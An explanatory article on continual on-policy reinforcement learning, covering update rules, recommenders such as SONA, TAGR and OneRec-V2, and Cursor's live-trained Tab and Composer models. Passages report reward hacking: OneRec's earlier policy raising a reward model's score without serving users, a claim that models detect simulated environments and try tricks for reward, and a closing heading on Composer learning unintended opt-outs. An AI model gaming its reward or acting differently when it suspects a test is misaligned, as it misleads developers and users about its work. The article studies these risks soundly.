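# Continual on-policy reinforcement learning: AI models whose weights keep updating during use

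## What continual on-policy learning is and what it needs

Continual on-policy reinforcement learning keeps training an AI model while people use it. The model acts, the system around it scores the result, and a training process adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. (Weights are the numbers that determine how the model responds to an input, and a large language model has billions of them.) The adjusted model then serves the next users, and its behaviour with them becomes the next batch of training data.

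Few AI products work this way. Most developers train a model, freeze its weights and release it, then train a successor when it falls behind. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026), which argues for changing this, calls the released model a "static artifact" and points out that developers discard the experience it gathers in use.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trying actions and receiving scores, has mostly followed the same practice of training a system and then fixing its weights. *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) calls this "train-then-fix" and reviews the field's famous successes, including the backgammon program TD-Gammon, the Go program AlphaGo and OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2. All of them learned before their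 public matches and played those matches with fixed weights.

A frozen model can still appear to learn. A chatbot may read notes from last week's conversations, or fetch documents that appeared after its training ended, and its answers will change even though its weights don't. The difference matters when something goes wrong. Somebody can delete a harmful document that a chatbot fetches, but nobody has a reliable way to remove a harmful pattern that training has put into the weights, as Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains.

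### The loop in six steps

For example, a program that drafts email replies has to repeat the following loop to keep learning from its users.

1. Serve the model. Servers run a copy of the current weights and produce drafts.
2. Record what it does. The system stores each incoming email, the draft, what the user did with it, and the probability the model gave to that draft. One complete recorded attempt is a rollout.
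3. Turn outcomes into reward. The reward is a number that scores an action or a whole attempt, and training tries to raise it. A draft that the user sends unchanged might earn 1 and a draft that the user deletes 0. Somebody has to decide what a half-rewritten draft earns. If users send short drafts more often because they are quicker to check, the model will learn to write short drafts, whether or not anyone wanted that.
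4. Compute an update. A training program works out how to change the weights so that drafts like the successful ones become more likely.
5. Check the new checkpoint. A checkpoint is a saved version of the weights. Before users get it, it has to pass a release check, which may be a set of automatic tests, a trial on a small share of users, a person's approval, or all of these.
6. Swap it in. The servers load the new weights, and the loop starts again.

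Ordinary model development has the same six steps, but they take months, and people carry the results from each step to the next. In continual learning, the steps repeat during use with few people involved. For the autocomplete feature in the code editor Cursor, one cycle takes one and a half to two hours.

The fifth step is hardest when the loop is fast. A test run once before launch covers weights that the next update will replace. Behdin and colleagues advise operators to keep measuring performance and safety while the system runs, and to have a fallback policy ready in case the learner behaves unexpectedly.

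### The update rule

A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. A language model fits this definition, with the text so far as the situation and the next token (a word or piece of one) as the action. Researchers can also treat a whole reply as a single action.

Most reinforcement learning on language models uses some version of the policy gradient, an update rule that makes sampled actions more or less likely according to their reward. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, gives it in this form:

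$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\;A_t\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, and $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy with those weights takes action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$. $J(\theta)$ is the average total reward this policy would earn, and $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction in which to change the weights so that the quantity after it rises fastest. $\tau$ is a rollout with steps from $t=0$ to $T$, and $p_\theta$ is the probability of each rollout under the current policy. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over rollouts from this policy. The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better the action turned out than the average action in that situation.

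For every action in the record, the rule computes the change in weights that would make the action more likely and multiplies it by the advantage. Actions that did better than average become more likely and the others less likely. The training program then takes a small step in the resulting direction, $\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\nabla_\theta J(\theta)$, where the learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the step.

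Training on live use is possible because the formula contains no model of the user or the world. The probability of a rollout is a product of factors, some from the policy and others from the world's responses. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the world's terms drop out of the gradient because they don't depend on the weights. A developer can therefore train on records and scores alone, without knowing why users delete drafts.

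The average $\mathbb{E}$ must be taken over rollouts from $p_\theta$, the version of the model currently being trained. Data from this version is on-policy, and data from an older version or any other source is off-policy.

Training on data from an older version of a policy can bias its updates. Suppose a policy has one weight, which the standard logistic function turns into a probability, and currently chooses action A with probability 0.8 and action B with probability 0.2. The term $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ is then $+0.2$ for A and $-0.8$ for B. Suppose also that both actions earn a reward of 1, and that the trainer multiplies this term by the raw reward instead of the advantage. On the policy's own data, the average is $0.8\times0.2-0.2\times0.8=0$, so the weight stays the same, as it should when neither action is better. If the data instead comes from an earlier version that chose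 A and B equally often, the average is $0.5\times0.2-0.5\times0.8=-0.3$. The update then pushes the policy towards B only because the earlier version chose B more often than the current one does.

In this small example, using the advantage would remove the error because neither action beats the average. It doesn't remove the error in general, and Lambert derives the bias that remains. A common correction multiplies each record by the action's current probability divided by its probability when it was taken. Here the ratios are 1.6 for A and 0.4 for B, which bring the sum back to zero. The second step of the loop has to store probabilities so that these ratios can be computed. The correction becomes unreliable when the two versions of the model differ greatly.

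Nobody meets the condition exactly. Lambert calls perfect synchronisation between the copy of the model that acts and the copy that trains technically impossible, and large training systems rely on nearly on-policy data being good enough. According to the book's *Definitions & Background* chapter, people who tune language models often count data as on-policy even if it came from the checkpoint at which tuning began.

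### How far an update moves the model, and what it may break

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes, it is

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

If $Q$ is the old policy from the toy case, with its even split, and $P$ is the current one, with 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is $0.8\ln1.6+0.2\ln0.4$, or about 0.19. Two identical policies give zero. If training went on until the policy chose A 99 times in 100, the divergence would rise to about 0.64. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ in that last comparison gives about 1.61, because the formula heavily penalises any outcome that the first distribution often produces and the second almost never does. KL divergence is therefore not a true distance, which would be the same in both directions. Lambert called it a distance in a lecture and has since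 issued a correction.

Developers often subtract a KL penalty from the reward to keep the model near a frozen reference copy. In a single training run, that copy is the model from before the run. When training continues indefinitely, the reference is harder to choose. A penalty against the original model will eventually hold back changes the developer wants. Using yesterday's model instead allows any amount of drift over time, as long as each day's change is small.

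Two problems recur in long training. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new. Wolfe notes in *Continual Learning with RL for LLMs* that this becomes very likely when the new data differs in kind from the old. Loss of plasticity is a decline in the network's ability to learn anything new.

Cost is a more mundane obstacle, since a full update touches every weight in the model. The usual way round this is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which freezes the main model and trains a small set of added weights, the adapter. Where the model has a weight matrix $W$, LoRA uses

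$$W'=W+BA$$

usually with a constant scaling factor in front of $BA$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16,777,216 numbers. Choose a rank of 8, and $B$ has 4,096 rows and 8 columns while $A$ has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they hold 65,536 numbers, 256 times fewer.

For reinforcement learning this small set seems to be enough, at least in runs of ordinary length. *LoRA Without Regret*, a report from the AI company Thinking Machines, found that adapters of rank 1 did as well as training all the weights when models were rewarded for correct answers to mathematics problems. The report attributes this to how little information a reward carries. The training used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each. If each attempt yields one bit (right or wrong), the whole run delivers about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for the model, the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1, has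 3 million weights. In supervised learning, the report found that adapters fall behind full training once the dataset exceeds their capacity. A reinforcement learning loop that ran for years might exceed it too, but none of the report's experiments ran long enough to test this. Adapters also have a practical advantage, since a server can keep many of them in memory beside one main model, which makes it easy to swap in a new version or restore an old one.

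### When is learning forever the right thing to do?

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines the kind of problem that calls for this technique as one in which "the best agents never stop learning". Most of the paper is spent defining "stop learning" precisely.

The definition starts from a set of fixed ways of behaving, called a basis and written $\Lambda_B$. For a neural network, the basis could be every possible setting of its weights. After each new experience, a learning rule such as gradient descent picks the member of the basis that will act next. An agent reaches the basis if its search ends, meaning that from some point on it always behaves like the same member. A continual learning agent never reaches the basis. Given an environment $e$, a performance measure $v$ and a set $\Lambda$ of agents that the designer could build, let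 $\Lambda^*$ be the agents in $\Lambda$ that perform best. The problem is one of continual reinforcement learning if no agent in $\Lambda^*$ ever reaches $\Lambda_B$.

Abel and colleagues illustrate the idea with a world that switches at random among ten versions of itself, each with its own best policy. At every time step there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a switch, and the learner isn't told when one happens. They ran the same simple learning algorithm in two forms, one with a constant step size and one whose step size shrank towards zero, so that it gradually stopped changing. Over 250 runs, the constant form earned more reward, a result they call unsurprising.

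Whether an agent counts as a continual learner depends on the basis. The chatbot with its notes counts as one if the basis contains only behaviours that ignore past conversations, because it keeps moving from one behaviour to another. It does not count if the basis is the set of possible weights, because its weights have stayed the same since its developer froze them. Abel and colleagues argue that the choice of basis is not arbitrary in practice, because hardware and budget determine what a designer can build and search. For a model that updates its weights during use, the natural basis is the set of possible weights.

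Behdin and colleagues argue that this definition covers a large class of real deployments. Their premise is Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is more complex than any agent within it can represent. If so, no weights a system can reach will be best for everything it will encounter. They add the condition that some reward signal still arrives after release, and call the combination "measurable deployment". Under these two conditions, a system that stops learning will perform worse than it could have. The conclusion depends on the big world hypothesis, and they give checkers as a counterexample. Researchers have solved the game, so a perfect checkers program has nothing left to learn.

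They also list what changes after release. The system's own actions change its surroundings, as when a recommender shifts its audience's tastes. The surroundings also change by themselves, owners and regulators change what they want from the system, and situations arise that no training set contained.

One case from Behdin and colleagues is the ride-hailing company Lyft, which in 2021 began matching drivers with riders using a system that updates its value estimates from live results. Every match moves a car, which changes the matching problem the system faces next. Behdin and colleagues report over $30 million in additional yearly revenue. They also quote Lyft's team as saying that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and describe how the company first alternated between policies in live operation to measure the new one's effect.

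Their own experiment is much smaller. A program has to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there while simulated rust slowly stiffens the joint. A learner that keeps updating copes with the rust over 250,000 steps, while frozen snapshots of it, taken every 30,000 steps, fall behind. Without rust, the later snapshots do just as well as the learner. This supports the argument in cases where the change is gradual and every step gets an exact score. It's weak evidence about large neural networks, because the learner was a simple linear model that chose among seven levels of force and was far less prone to forgetting than a language model.

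I think it helps to separate two claims here.

The premise implies, almost by definition, that the best possible agent would keep learning. Whether current learning algorithms would beat a frozen model that is regularly retrained is an empirical question, and the answer depends on forgetting, plasticity and, above all, the reward. Behdin and colleagues restrict their thesis to cases where the reward signal "can be trusted". This restriction is mild for ride matching, but it excludes a good deal for a general assistant, whose users may reward a pleasant answer over a true one.

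One objection is that a frozen policy is safer because engineers can test it exhaustively. They answer that the world changes, so a frozen policy either degrades or needs people to step in, and both carry risks. That is fair, but it doesn't establish whether a frozen policy is riskier than one that keeps learning. Another objection is that a model can adapt through the text in its context window, without changing its weights. They grant that this could count as continual learning in principle, but regard it as an open question whether a finite window can support enough exploration, or let the model trace a late reward back to the action that earned it.

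Behdin and colleagues address the objection that companies already retrain their models regularly, which is the objection closest to their own position. They accept that periodic retraining is a learning rule too. Under it, performance declines until somebody notices, jumps after retraining and then declines again. They want a system that itself determines when and how to update. On this view, continual learning differs from the usual practice in degree, and much of the difference lies in how many decisions people still make.

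### Five questions to ask of any such system

1. Do the weights change during use? A system that only adds to its notes or its document store avoids most of the difficulties above, and its success is no evidence that anyone has overcome them.
2. Does the data come from the current model? It may be minutes old or months old, and it may come from human demonstrators or another model altogether.
3. How broad is the task? A system that only matches cars to riders has few other abilities to forget, and its reward is fairly easy to define. A general-purpose model has a great many abilities, and no single number captures whether it is doing well.
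4. How long has the loop run? Loss of plasticity builds up over long training, so a short trial can miss it entirely.
5. Which decisions do people still make? They may choose the reward, approve each release, or decide when to roll back.

Some of those decisions are easy to overlook, such as how to set the learning rate. Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Lifetime tuning is incompatible with continual reinforcement learning*, object to how researchers choose such settings. In work on Atari games, a standard test for reinforcement learning, researchers try each candidate setting for 200 million frames of play, keep the best, and then report its results over the same 200 million frames. Developers can't do that with a live product, because they would have to run the deployment to its end, choose the settings that had worked, and start again from the first day.

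## Recommendation systems that update every few minutes

Companies that recommend songs, videos and advertisements have for years updated their models during use, because new items and new users arrive all day. The Ekko system at the Chinese company Tencent sent weight changes to servers around the world in 2.4 seconds and served more than a billion users a day (Sima, Fu and colleagues, *Ekko*, 2022).

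Older recommenders score a list of candidate items. Newer generative recommenders work more like language models. Each item has a short code made of tokens, and the model generates the code of the item to recommend. Such a model is a policy in the sense used above, with the user's history as the situation and the code as the action.

### How SONA turns listening into new weights

The *Sona Technical Report* (2026) describes SONA, a generative recommender for Yandex Music. Yandex engineers tested it on My Vibe, a stream that starts playing on a smart speaker without the listener naming an artist or a mood. An encoder reads up to 8,192 events from the listener's history, a decoder generates candidate tracks, and a Ranking Module ranks them.

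Suppose a listener finishes a recommended song at noon. The event goes to a stream processor, which groups each listener's events into sessions. A session stays open for at least 15 minutes and closes after a few minutes without activity.

The system then has to reconstruct the input the model used to choose the song. When the server handled the request, it logged it, including where the listener's history ended at that moment. The stream processor looks up this entry and sends the session back to the serving software, which rebuilds the input with the same code that produced the recommendation. Without this step, the trainer would adjust the weights for an input the model never received.

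Filters remove bots, suspected fraud and listeners with very short histories. The remaining samples go into a queue, and the trainer processes them in order of arrival. Every 10 minutes it uploads a checkpoint, which the servers fetch.

The song from noon typically influences the live model at about 12:45. The median delay is 45 minutes, and the 99th percentile is 60 minutes. The session window and the upload interval account for 25 of the 45 minutes, and processing, queueing, training and uploading take up the rest. About four other checkpoints go live in the meantime, so the data is always a few versions behind the model.

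Candidate versions of SONA can train alongside the live version. Each has its own session rules, filters and stream of samples, and all the streams come from a single pass over the user events. Engineers can therefore keep a candidate as up to date as the live version.

In a seven-day A/B test, SONA served a randomly chosen 15% of users. Compared with an older system of more than 15 candidate generators and several ranking models, it raised the number of active users by 4.53% and listening time by 6.30%. The test didn't include a frozen copy of SONA, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from updating every 10 minutes.

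### Why SONA is not doing reinforcement learning

SONA's training minimises the sum of three losses:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{rollout}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{impression}}$$

The first is next-token prediction, which makes the decoder more likely to produce the codes of tracks that listeners engaged with. The other two are distillation losses, which train one model to reproduce another's outputs. A larger teacher model scores tracks that the current decoder has just proposed ($\mathcal{L}_{\text{rollout}}$) and tracks that listeners were offered ($\mathcal{L}_{\text{impression}}$), and the Ranking Module learns to give the same scores. The teacher stays frozen during this training, and a newer copy replaces it every 24 hours.

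The rollouts are on-policy because the current decoder generates them. But a high score for a proposed track only trains the Ranking Module to predict that score. It doesn't directly make the decoder more likely to propose the track again, as a policy gradient would.

Next-token prediction on liked tracks has the same form as reinforcement learning's policy gradient with raw rewards, if liked tracks get a reward of 1 and all others get 0. Both raise the log-probability of the liked tracks and leave the rest out of the sum. The two would be identical if the tracks were sampled from the current decoder. They aren't, because SONA learns from production logs, and the older system still chose the music for most listeners during the test, so SONA was largely imitating that system's successful choices.

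The Yandex engineers call their recipe "fully supervised". They adopt a training stage only after a controlled comparison shows that it helps, and they have not yet run that comparison for reinforcement learning.

### Sampling from the current policy at Kuaishou

The Chinese video company Kuaishou has gone further with TAGR, a system that picks live-streamed advertisements in which a presenter sells products that can change within minutes. The model first learns by next-token prediction for 20,000 steps, while a separate reward model learns to predict how users will respond (Ye, Liu and colleagues, *TAGR*, 2026). After that, the supervised training continues, with a short burst of reinforcement learning every 200 steps.

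In each burst, the current policy generates 20 candidate advertisements for a user's request. The candidates receive two kinds of reward. One measures how similar a candidate is to the advertisement the user actually chose next. The other comes from the reward model and combines the predicted chance that the user will enter the live stream with the advertisement's predicted commercial value. For each kind, the trainer compares the candidates with one another:

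$$\hat A_k=\mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{r_k-\mu}{\sigma+\epsilon},\,-2.5,\,2.5\Big)$$

Here $r_k$ is the reward of candidate $k$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Clipping keeps the result between −2.5 and 2.5. Four candidates with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 would get advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The update makes the last two more likely and the first two less likely. This method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), is also common in training language models.

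TAGR's actions are therefore on-policy, but much of its reward is predicted. The model can learn from the score of a candidate it generated even if no user sees that candidate.

The bursts are intermittent because the two kinds of training interfere with each other. When Ye and colleagues applied reinforcement learning continuously, the next-token loss began to swing between about 1.5 and 2.0 and stalled at 1.68. With intermittent bursts it settled at 1.53, for a third of the training cost. They also measured how often the advertisement a user entered next was among the model's top 128 suggestions:

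| Training | Hit rate in the top 128 |
|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.7468 |
| With GRPO on candidates from an older policy | 0.6982 |
| With continuous on-policy GRPO | 0.7469 |
| With intermittent on-policy GRPO | 0.7723 |

So on this measure, adding continuous reinforcement learning did not improve on supervised training alone, and learning from an older policy's candidates made the model worse. The schedule mattered as much as how fresh the data was.

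Ye and colleagues then ran an A/B test for several weeks on 10% of traffic, with more than 40 million users. TAGR raised advertising revenue by 16.1% over an older, non-generative system. The reinforcement learning stage added 2.6 percentage points of that gain, which was 13.5% without it. Kuaishou's earlier generative recommender had already raised revenue by 6.1% over the same older system. Better item codes and a better model of the user added the remaining 7.4 points of the 13.5% gain.

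Another Kuaishou system, OneRec-V2, learns from users' real reactions. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) explains that the previous version relied on a reward model, so the policy could raise its score without serving users better, a problem called reward hacking. In the new version, a video gets an advantage of +1 if its viewing time, adjusted for the video's length and the user's habits, is in the top quarter. A video the user marks with "dislike" gets −1, and other videos have no effect on training.

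The engineers compared two training sets of about the same size, one containing only videos that the older pipeline had recommended and the other also including OneRec's own recommendations. When trained only on the older pipeline's recommendations, the model reduced video views on the main app by 0.9% and comments by 5.0%, relative to the previous version. When its own recommendations were included, views rose by 0.7% and comments by 6.4%. Watch time rose in both cases, though by less when the model learned from its own recommendations. This is fairly direct evidence from live users that on-policy data helps, on a task where the reward is easy to collect.

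### Swapping weights while requests arrive

A new checkpoint is of little use if loading it stalls the app. Kuaishou serves its generative recommenders with software called RecoGEM, which handles up to 107 weight updates a minute, according to *RecoGEM* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). That figure counts each update on each server separately and covers several models, so no single model changes 107 times a minute.

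RecoGEM loads the new version of the model alongside the old one and checks that it is compatible with the serving software. It then briefly holds new requests while those already running finish on the old weights, so that every request runs on one consistent set of weights. Once they finish, RecoGEM switches a pointer to the new version and releases the waiting requests, and the old version can be deleted.

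Kuaishou's earlier method rebuilt the whole serving program for each update, and the slowest 1% of requests took two to three times as long during each rebuild. Yang and colleagues found that with RecoGEM, 99% of requests finished within 80 milliseconds throughout a 24-hour period, even as traffic rose from about 5,000 to more than 50,000 requests a second.

RecoGEM's check establishes only that the new weights will run. Companies have used different methods to check whether new weights also make good recommendations. *Trinity* (2026), a recommender for new users, accepts a new checkpoint only if it ranks items more accurately than the live one and its predicted click rates stay close to the real ones. Ekko skips testing before release to save time. Because an update may use only a few seconds of data, it can be noisy enough to do harm, so Sima and colleagues keep a baseline model running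 on a small share of traffic. If the live model starts to do worse than the baseline, the software rolls it back.

### When the system shapes its own data

A recommender learns from how people respond to its recommendations, which may themselves change what people want. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019) models a user's interests at the next step as depending on their present interests, the recommendation and their response to it. It calls the loop degenerate if those interests can drift arbitrarily far from where they began.

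Researchers disagree about how often such loops narrow what people see. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) found that users became more alike with every cycle, and that those who became most alike were served worst. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), however, one algorithm made users steadily more similar while another left their differences intact. In one case in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022), feedback reduced the similarity between users.

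The closest study of generative recommenders is *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* by Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026). They had language models play up to 20,000 shoppers and retrained the recommenders after each of 15 rounds. The generative systems kept recommending a wider range of products than the older types did, but the codes they produced still became more concentrated. This evidence is suggestive at best, because simulated shoppers may not change their tastes as real ones do.

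Results from live users are mixed too. When OneRec-V2 handled every request in a test group, comments on the main app rose by 29% over the previous version, but views of new videos fell by 45%. Its reward includes nothing for showing new videos, though this may not be the whole cause, because the model's architecture had also changed. TAGR, by contrast, raised revenue from new live streams by 18.4%.

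Feedback loops also make harm harder to detect. In an A/B test, the new and old algorithms often train on the same pool of data, so each learns partly from the other's users. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) calls this "symbiosis bias". In a seven-day test of SONA, Yandex engineers saw no decline in how much new content listeners explored, and they suggest that training on production logs might explain this. If SONA takes over the service, those logs will record its own choices, and the test can't show what happens then. SONA already draws on a smaller part of the catalogue than the older system. Yandex plans a several-month test before releasing it to everyone.

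### How far this carries over to a general-purpose model

Moving the weights is not the main obstacle. The two RecoGEM models with published sizes have 0.2 billion and 4 billion weights, far fewer than the largest language models, but *fabric-lib* (2025) describes moving a trillion weights from training machines to inference machines in 1.3 seconds. A less specialised setup in *FlashNext-RL* (2026) took 15 to 18 seconds for about 260 gigabytes, with text generation paused meanwhile. Even that would be tolerable every 10 minutes. Long requests are more awkward. RecoGEM can wait for running requests because they end within a fraction of a second, whereas a language model may work on one task for hours. Its operator must either keep the old weights loaded or change the model partway through. (The serving and training copies can also disagree numerically, which causes separate trouble.)

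A language model has a much larger range of actions than a recommendation system. SONA can output only codes that correspond to real tracks in the catalogue, because the software blocks all others. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has $10^{2500}$ possible replies of 500 tokens. Twenty samples are enough to find the best of several advertisements, but twenty replies to a hard question may not include a good one.

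Feedback on a song arrives within minutes in a form that a computer can score, but it is a proxy for outcomes that take longer to measure. OneRec-V2 rewards viewing time because it tends to correlate with people returning to the app, and its engineers say they have not yet optimised long-term value directly. With a general assistant, a user who leaves without comment may be satisfied or may have given up, and a mistake in a program or a contract may take months to surface.

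When a music service makes a bad recommendation, the listener usually just skips the song. Yandex also kept its fixed business rules in place during the SONA test, so some outputs could never reach a listener, however the weights changed. A general assistant may give medical advice or delete files, and nobody can list in advance every output to block. Ekko's approach of releasing updates first and rolling them back later is much harder to defend when the harm can't be undone.

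The biggest difference from a general-purpose model may be the number of skills each update has to preserve. TAGR's supervised steps protect its model because fresh logs cover nearly everything the model has to do, and Trinity can judge a checkpoint with two measurements for the same reason. A day of conversations with a general-purpose model would use only some of its abilities. A language that few users speak might not appear, and neither the training data nor a quick release check would reveal that the model was losing it.

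## A code assistant retrained from its users every few hours

The code editor Cursor has run this kind of loop on language models. Its autocomplete feature, Tab, predicts a programmer's next change each time they type a character or move the cursor. If the model is confident enough, the editor shows the prediction as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Like a skipped song, an ignored suggestion is quick feedback that a computer can score. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) reported that Tab handled over 400 million requests a day.

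### When to suggest nothing

Wrong suggestions distract programmers. Even a more capable model would make some, because the code written so far often isn't enough to predict what the programmer will do next. In those cases it is best to suggest nothing.

A code assistant can avoid showing bad suggestions by filtering them out. In 2022 the programmer Parth Thakkar found that GitHub Copilot, a competitor of Cursor, computed a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. Cursor's engineers wanted the Tab model itself to stop producing bad suggestions, so they trained it with a policy gradient.

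Jackson and colleagues illustrate the reward with a simple version. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75\,p-0.25\,(1-p)=p-0.25$$

A suggestion with a 20% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of $0.15-0.20=-0.05$, so showing nothing, which has a reward of 0, is better. At 30% the expected reward is $0.225-0.175=+0.05$, so the suggestion is worth showing. The two options are equal at 25%. A developer who wanted a different threshold $t$ could reward acceptance with $1-t$ and rejection with $-t$.

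The model only has to become more likely to make suggestions in situations where they have earned reward, and it never has to output $p$. Jackson and colleagues presume that it forms some internal estimate of the chance of acceptance. The reward they actually use is more complicated, because it also accounts for the length of a suggestion and whether the model can jump to another place in the code and suggest something there.

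The method needs some randomness in the model's behaviour. If Tab never made a suggestion in a certain situation, no user could accept one there, so the training data would never show that users wanted one.

### Why every update needs a new release

Each update changes the policy, so data collected before it becomes off-policy. Reweighting the old data can correct for some of the difference, but the new checkpoint may write suggestions that the old one almost never wrote, and the old data contains few user reactions to those.

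Cursor therefore releases the new checkpoint and collects fresh data for the next training step, a process that took 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab receives 400 million requests a day, or about 33 million in two hours, though it doesn't make a suggestion for all of them.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Since $0.79\times1.28\approx1.01$, users accepted about as many suggestions as before for the same number of requests. Nearly all of the change came from making fewer suggestions that users would reject. For example, if users had accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions from the old model, they would accept about 303 of 790 from the new one, and rejected suggestions would fall from 700 to 487.

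This is a useful result on a narrow task. Jackson and colleagues don't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effects of any other differences between the two models, and they don't say how many updates the result took.

### From one suggestion to a whole task

Composer is Cursor's coding agent. A programmer describes a change in ordinary language, and Composer reads files, edits code and runs commands, sometimes over dozens of steps. Cursor first trains it in simulations of a programmer's computer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a second stage, in which Composer learns from its users.

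Their main argument for live training is that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. A developer can train a model to play the user, but that model's errors then become part of the training. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, gives another reason in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, an interview with him and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the infrastructure company Fireworks. He says a model can sometimes detect that an environment is simulated, and then tries tricks to get a better reward. Training with real users involves no simulated user or environment for the model to detect.

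Cursor begins each cycle by collecting billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current checkpoint. Its software converts the users' reactions into rewards, and the trainer uses them to adjust all of the model's weights. Cursor then runs tests on the new checkpoint, including its own benchmark, CursorBench. If it finds no significant regressions, it releases the checkpoint in Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model for the user.

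The whole cycle takes about five hours, and copying the weights accounts for little of that. A full snapshot of Composer 2 is about a terabyte, but many weights stay the same from one training step to the next. Dzhulgakov told Sequoia Capital that sending only the changes might cut the transfer to a twentieth of that size, and that the servers pause for perhaps 30 seconds to load them. The two companies built this technology for simulated training, and the live loop uses it too.

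Jackson and colleagues report three results from A/B tests of Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (delay) | −10.3% |

All three improved, two of them only slightly. Cursor has not published the underlying rates, the length of the tests or the margins of error.

### Why the batches have to be large

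Small effects are hard to distinguish from chance. Assume that users originally sent a dissatisfied follow-up in 10% of conversations. A relative fall of 3.13% brings that to 9.687%. The standard formula for the number of conversations needed in each arm of the test (the group with the new model and the group with the old one) is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

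Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates. The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With these rates, $n$ is about 142,000 conversations per arm.

The number of conversations needed grows with the inverse square of the difference. If ten equal updates had together produced the fall, confirming the effect of any one of them would take about 14 million conversations per arm. A release check within a five-hour cycle can therefore catch a checkpoint that has clearly got worse, but it can't confirm that users are 0.3% less likely to complain.

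Training has much the same problem, because an update is an average over noisy records, and halving the error in that average takes four times as many records. A single attempt by a coding agent can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so billions of tokens may contain relatively few records. At 100,000 tokens per conversation, five billion tokens is only 50,000 conversations.

Live training is also noisier than simulated training because each request produces only one attempt. In simulation, the model can try the same task 16 or 128 times, and the trainer can compare the attempts, as Kuaishou's TAGR does with its 20 candidate advertisements. When a user asks Composer to fix a bug and its only answer fails, the trainer can't easily tell whether the attempt was poor or the bug was hard.

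A trainer needs more conversations when it sees only one attempt at each task. Suppose half of all requests are easy, with a 90% success rate, and half are hard, with a 20% success rate. A trainer with many attempts at each task can subtract that task's own success rate from each result, which leaves a variance of $0.9\times0.1=0.09$ for the easy tasks and $0.2\times0.8=0.16$ for the hard ones, or 0.125 on average. With one attempt per task, the trainer can subtract only the overall success rate of 55%, which leaves a variance of $0.55\times0.45\approx0.25$. It would need roughly twice as many conversations for an equally precise update. A separate model that estimated the difficulty of each request could eliminate some of the extra conversations, but Cursor hasn't said whether it uses one.

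Including older records would make the batches larger, but Jackson and colleagues warn that such off-policy training would increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. They keep the data "fully or almost-fully on-policy", which leaves expensive hardware idle while the next batch accumulates. Cassano calls the live method "pretty inefficient" for this reason. Cursor's simulated training avoids the wait by collecting attempts and updating the weights at the same time, so some attempts come from a slightly older version of the model.

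Jackson and colleagues also want to tailor versions of Composer to particular organisations. Noise will probably be the main difficulty, because few companies produce hundreds of thousands of coding conversations in a week, let alone in five hours.

### The model has to be good already

Although Cursor has many real users, it first teaches Composer to reason and call tools in simulation, and releases it only once the team is happy with it. Cassano says in the interview that people won't use a bad model, so a bad model gets no feedback to learn from. Dzhulgakov adds that a failed attempt in simulation wastes some computing time, whereas one in production gives a customer a bad experience. Training on live use therefore leaves less room to try strange things, and he describes its contribution as the cherry on top.

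The size of the A/B results fits this description. They are evidence that live training can slightly improve a competent coding agent, but we can't tell from them whether it could teach a model a substantial new skill.

### Two reward hacks

Cursor's engineers designed Tab's reward to let the model opt out by showing nothing, which always earns zero. Composer learned two ways of opting out that they had not intended.

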